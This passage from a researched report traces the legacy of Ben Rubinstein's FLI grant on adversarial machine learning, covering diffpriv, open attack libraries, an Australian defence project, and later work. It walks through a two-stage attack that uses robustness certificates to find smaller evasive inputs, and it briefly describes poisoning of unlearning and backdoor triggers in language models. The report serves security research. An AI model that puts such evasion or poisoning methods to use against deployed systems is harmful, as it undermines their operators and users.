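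In *Pain-Free Random Differential Privacy with Sensitivity Sampling*, Rubinstein and Aldà (2017) dealt with programs where it is hard to calculate how much one record might change the output. Their method runs the program on many random pairs of datasets that differ in one record, and sets the amount of noise based on how much the output changes. Its guarantee is weaker than ordinary differential privacy because it can fail for a small share of possible pairs.

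Rubinstein and Aldà (2017) turned this method into *diffpriv*, a free package for the statistical language R. In their demonstration, they used it to look for the most common letter in the names of ten computer scientists. The true answer is "e", but the private answer was "c". The paper's acknowledgements list the Australian Research Council and a German research programme, but not FLI.

Like the software that Rubinstein promised FLI, diffpriv was meant to work on any program without new mathematics from the user. But it adds noise to protect data and does not search a model for weaknesses, so it cannot count as the promised tool. According to R Observatory's *diffpriv*, the package has had one release, in July 2017, and still gets about 3,500 downloads a year. CRAN, the main repository for R packages, warned that it would archive diffpriv unless someone fixed its failed checks by 31 August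 2026.

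## The promised software and the work that followed

The tool that Rubinstein promised FLI has no known public release. The university's project record lists only the two papers on attacks. FLI's grant page, dated February 2023, still carries the original sentence that a key output "will be usable software tools", although the funding period ended in 2018. The group may still have written such a tool and kept it inside the university or given it directly to an organisation that wanted its systems tested.

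### What the group built

The clearest evidence of working software is the face demonstration Kumar described in 2016. Han and Rubinstein open their evasion paper with a very similar example, possibly from the same program. An SVM face recogniser correctly identifies photographs of two people, "Adam" and "Lucas", but identifies Adam's photograph as Lucas after changes to it that are too small for a person to notice. Such a demonstration shows that an attack can work on one model, but a company could not use it to test its own models.

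The paper's experiments also needed research code, which attacked many SVMs and an RBF network. This code is closer to the promised tool, but much narrower. The paper gives a formula for the slope of the RBF score, so attacking these SVMs did not require automatic differentiation. The size of each step also depended on the type of data. For their gradient-quotient method, Han and Rubinstein let the most-changed pixel move by 5 to 10 grey levels in the first step, and by more in later steps. Automatic differentiation computes slopes, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a small change in a blood-glucose reading, which has no grey levels.

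Rubinstein released other software in these years, including diffpriv and, with Neil Marchant, code accompanying a 2017 paper on evaluating programs that match database records. Neither of the papers in the project record has a known code release. A maintained tool would also have needed documentation, support and regular updates, which would have been hard to fund with such a small grant.

### Open tools built on the same idea

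Other researchers released open-source tools of this kind while the grant was running. Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot launched CleverHans in 2016. Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge at the University of Tübingen followed with Foolbox in 2017, and IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox in 2018.

These attack libraries rely on the central idea of Rubinstein's abstract. Developers usually build neural networks in frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which compute derivatives automatically because training requires them. Training uses derivatives with respect to the model's internal weights, while an attack library uses derivatives with respect to the input to calculate how to change that input. The same attack code can therefore run on many different models, as Rubinstein had expected.

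IBM's toolbox comes closest to Rubinstein's plan, because it covers both evasion and poisoning and works with SVMs as well as neural networks. But none of the three gives the advice he wanted his software to offer. Users of the open libraries have to choose the attacks and interpret the results themselves, which takes expertise because a poorly chosen attack can make a weak model look robust, as Han and Rubinstein's ten-class experiments showed.

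### How the funders assessed the round

Neither funder singled out Rubinstein's project in its published assessment. Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects in its review so that its rough impressions would not damage anyone's reputation. It thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. It thought nine others were unlikely to have happened without the grant round, and it might have funded them itself. Another 16 grants went to policy and strategy projects, to people or groups in the effective altruism community, or to a rationality training centre and its summer programme.

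These groups cover 29 of the 37 grants if they do not overlap. Rubinstein's project does not appear to fit any of the categories that make up the group of 16, so it was probably in the group of four, the group of nine or the eight grants that the review leaves out. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in these judgments because it had not evaluated the projects in depth.

In its 2016 annual report, the Future of Life Institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers across all grantees, or slightly more than one per team. It described the work of more than ten grantees as examples, but not Rubinstein's. The report also counted workshops, courses and news articles, but not software, so one cannot tell from its totals whether any team had delivered a tool.

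### The defence project

In 2017, while the FLI grant was still running, Rubinstein began work under a research contract titled "Adversarial Machine Learning for Cyber", according to the University of Melbourne's *Prof Ben Rubinstein*. The Australian Department of Defence funded the contract. Abraham, de Vel and Montague set out the plan with researchers from Melbourne, Swinburne University and Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cyber-Security* (2018).

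One of the project's three aims was to evaluate learning systems "for fundamental vulnerability to attacks through data manipulation", which is very close to the aim of the FLI project. Rubinstein warned in his summary for FLI that attackers could exploit adaptability, the characteristic that makes learning systems useful. Abraham and colleagues similarly wrote that "the very property that makes machine learning desirable—adaptability—is a vulnerability". Both documents mention glucose monitors, credit risk and electricity grids. Rubinstein or a colleague probably reused the argument from one proposal in the other.

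The scoping study also describes a real case of evasion involving VirusTotal, an online service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus scanners. In 2014 the researcher Brandon Dixon found that three hacker groups had been using the service to refine their code, adding, deleting and modifying lines until the scanners no longer detected the malware. The attackers needed only the scanners' verdicts, whereas Rubinstein's planned tool needed the model's code. The case also shows that attackers can use a testing service as easily as defenders can.

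The defence project concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. For a first test, the researchers simulated a network of eight switches and three computers. The attacker started with two computers and the two switches connected to them, and the defender had to protect the third computer, a server. In each round the attacker could infect every switch next to an infected one, while the defender could cut only one link.

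The learning program saved the server by giving up the next two switches and cutting two links beyond them, rather than making the more obvious first move of cutting a link next to an infected switch. The test was easy in one important respect, because the defender always had accurate information about which switches the attacker had infected. Abraham and colleagues planned to remove this assumption and eventually use real traffic records.

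They also promised a platform for demonstrating attacks and defences to defence clients, a more modest goal than the general-purpose software in the FLI proposal.

### How certificates can help an attacker

If an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. A robustness certificate avoids this ambiguity by guaranteeing that no change to a particular input smaller than a stated radius can alter the model's answer. An organisation might publish the certificate with each prediction to show how reliable it is. But *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that certificates can help an attacker find smaller changes that fool the model. Rubinstein co-wrote the paper, as did Paul Montague, who had co-written the defence scoping study. The paper appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2024.

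Most of their experiments used randomised smoothing. The model classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the share of copies that receive the most common answer and p₂ the share that receive the second most common. The certified radius is

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In practice the method uses a low estimate of p₁ and a high estimate of p₂, so the guarantee holds with high probability. With σ = 0.5, a p₁ of 90% and a p₂ of 10% give a radius of about 0.64, while 60% and 40% give only 0.13 because the two shares are closer. A radius of 0.64 covers changing one pixel by up to 64% of the brightness range, or 100 pixels by up to 6.4% each.

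The attack uses these radii in two stages:

1. **Finding an input that fools the model.** The certificate rules out every input within its radius, so the attacker does not waste time searching there. Each step goes in the direction that most reduces the gap between the top two classes, and is long enough to leave the certified region. The attacker repeats this until the model gives a different answer.
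2. **Making the change smaller.** The altered input has a certificate too, which now guarantees the wrong answer. Suppose the altered input is 3 units from the original and has a certified radius of 0.8. The attacker can move it almost 0.8 units back towards the original, to a distance of about 2.2, and the model will still be wrong. If the certificate there has a radius of 0.3, the next move brings the distance down to about 1.9.

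The second stage works because a certificate shows only that the answer is stable, and a wrong answer can be stable too. A certificate for the altered input might even make a user trust the wrong answer more.

Cullen and colleagues compared their attack with several others, the strongest of which was projected gradient descent (PGD), which is closely related to the method in Rubinstein's FLI abstract. The table gives results at σ = 0.5 for handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs from 1,000 classes (ImageNet). The median change covers only successful attacks.

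| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median change | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | With certificates | 90% | 2.02 | 0.34 s |
| MNIST | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 2.04 s |
| CIFAR-10 | With certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 0.53 s |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 2.17 s |
| ImageNet | With certificates | 63% | 1.14 | 4.49 s |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 51.46 s |

On the two smaller datasets, the new attack succeeded about as often as PGD, made changes 7% to 10% smaller, and took a quarter of the time or less. The ImageNet result looks more impressive but is harder to interpret, because PGD fooled the model on more images there. If the additional images were harder to attack, they would have raised PGD's median change size.

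Every successful change lies outside the certified radius of the original input, so the attack does not break any certificate. It can help a defender measure how much the certificates understate the model's robustness. On CIFAR-10, the changes were typically 56% larger than the certified radius, so the smallest change that would fool the model on a typical image is between 1 and about 1.56 times that radius.

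Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential. They also suggest releasing only the predicted class, because an attacker who knows σ can calculate the radius from the shares p₁ and p₂ if the organisation publishes them. An attacker could still train a substitute model and attack that, as Han and Rubinstein had done, but this would take more effort. Cullen and colleagues left testing this defence to future work.

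The experiments are stronger evidence that certificates help an attacker than that publishing them is dangerous. They assume an attacker who knows the noise level and can calculate the model's derivatives, and who could therefore probably compute the certificates anyway. Publication would matter more for an attacker with less access, but the main experiments do not cover that case.

The researchers published their code, so others can use this attack. The release is research code for one kind of attack, not the general testing tool Rubinstein had proposed.

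### Other later work and its link to the grant

Rubinstein had already studied how an attacker could exploit a guarantee in machine unlearning, which removes the influence of a person's data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In *Hard to Forget* (2022), Marchant, Rubinstein and Scott Alfeld considered methods that certify that the updated model is almost indistinguishable from a retrained one. These methods make small updates and retrain fully only when the accumulated error becomes too large. The researchers designed poisoned training data that forces a full retraining when someone asks to delete it. The privacy guarantee still holds, but unlearning no longer saves the organisation computation.

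Rubinstein's recent work continues in the same areas. The University of Melbourne lists a 2025 research contract on attacks and defences in reinforcement learning, and a 2025 position paper titled *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. Other papers from 2025 and 2026 concern large language models, including unlearning in several languages and backdoor attacks that carry over from one language to another. Backdoor attacks are a form of poisoning that makes a model misbehave when an input contains a particular trigger. Rubinstein is now Deputy Dean (Research) and Professor in AI Safety at Melbourne, according to Building 4.0. He also co-leads a project on human-AI teams for cybersecurity, with 16 experts from seven American and Australian universities.

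Rubinstein has made no known statement about how the FLI grant affected this later research. The strongest evidence of a connection is the defence project, which began during the grant and had a similar aim and rationale. It also involved some of the same people. Rubinstein and his co-authors on the two papers in the project record, Yi Han, Tansu Alpcan and Christopher Leckie, wrote a 2018 paper on network defence with the three researchers who wrote the scoping study. The grant may have helped this group form or given it early results to build on.

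But Abraham and colleagues credit the Department of Defence, and staff from its research agency and Data61, with supporting the defence project. They cite FLI's research priorities as one reason the subject matters, which suggests that FLI's agenda helped make the case for the project, but is not evidence that the grant did. Rubinstein was also working on the subject before the grant, and the title of his FLI project closely resembles that of a book chapter he co-wrote in 2014, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. The work on certificates and unlearning came later still, so its connection to the grant is weaker.
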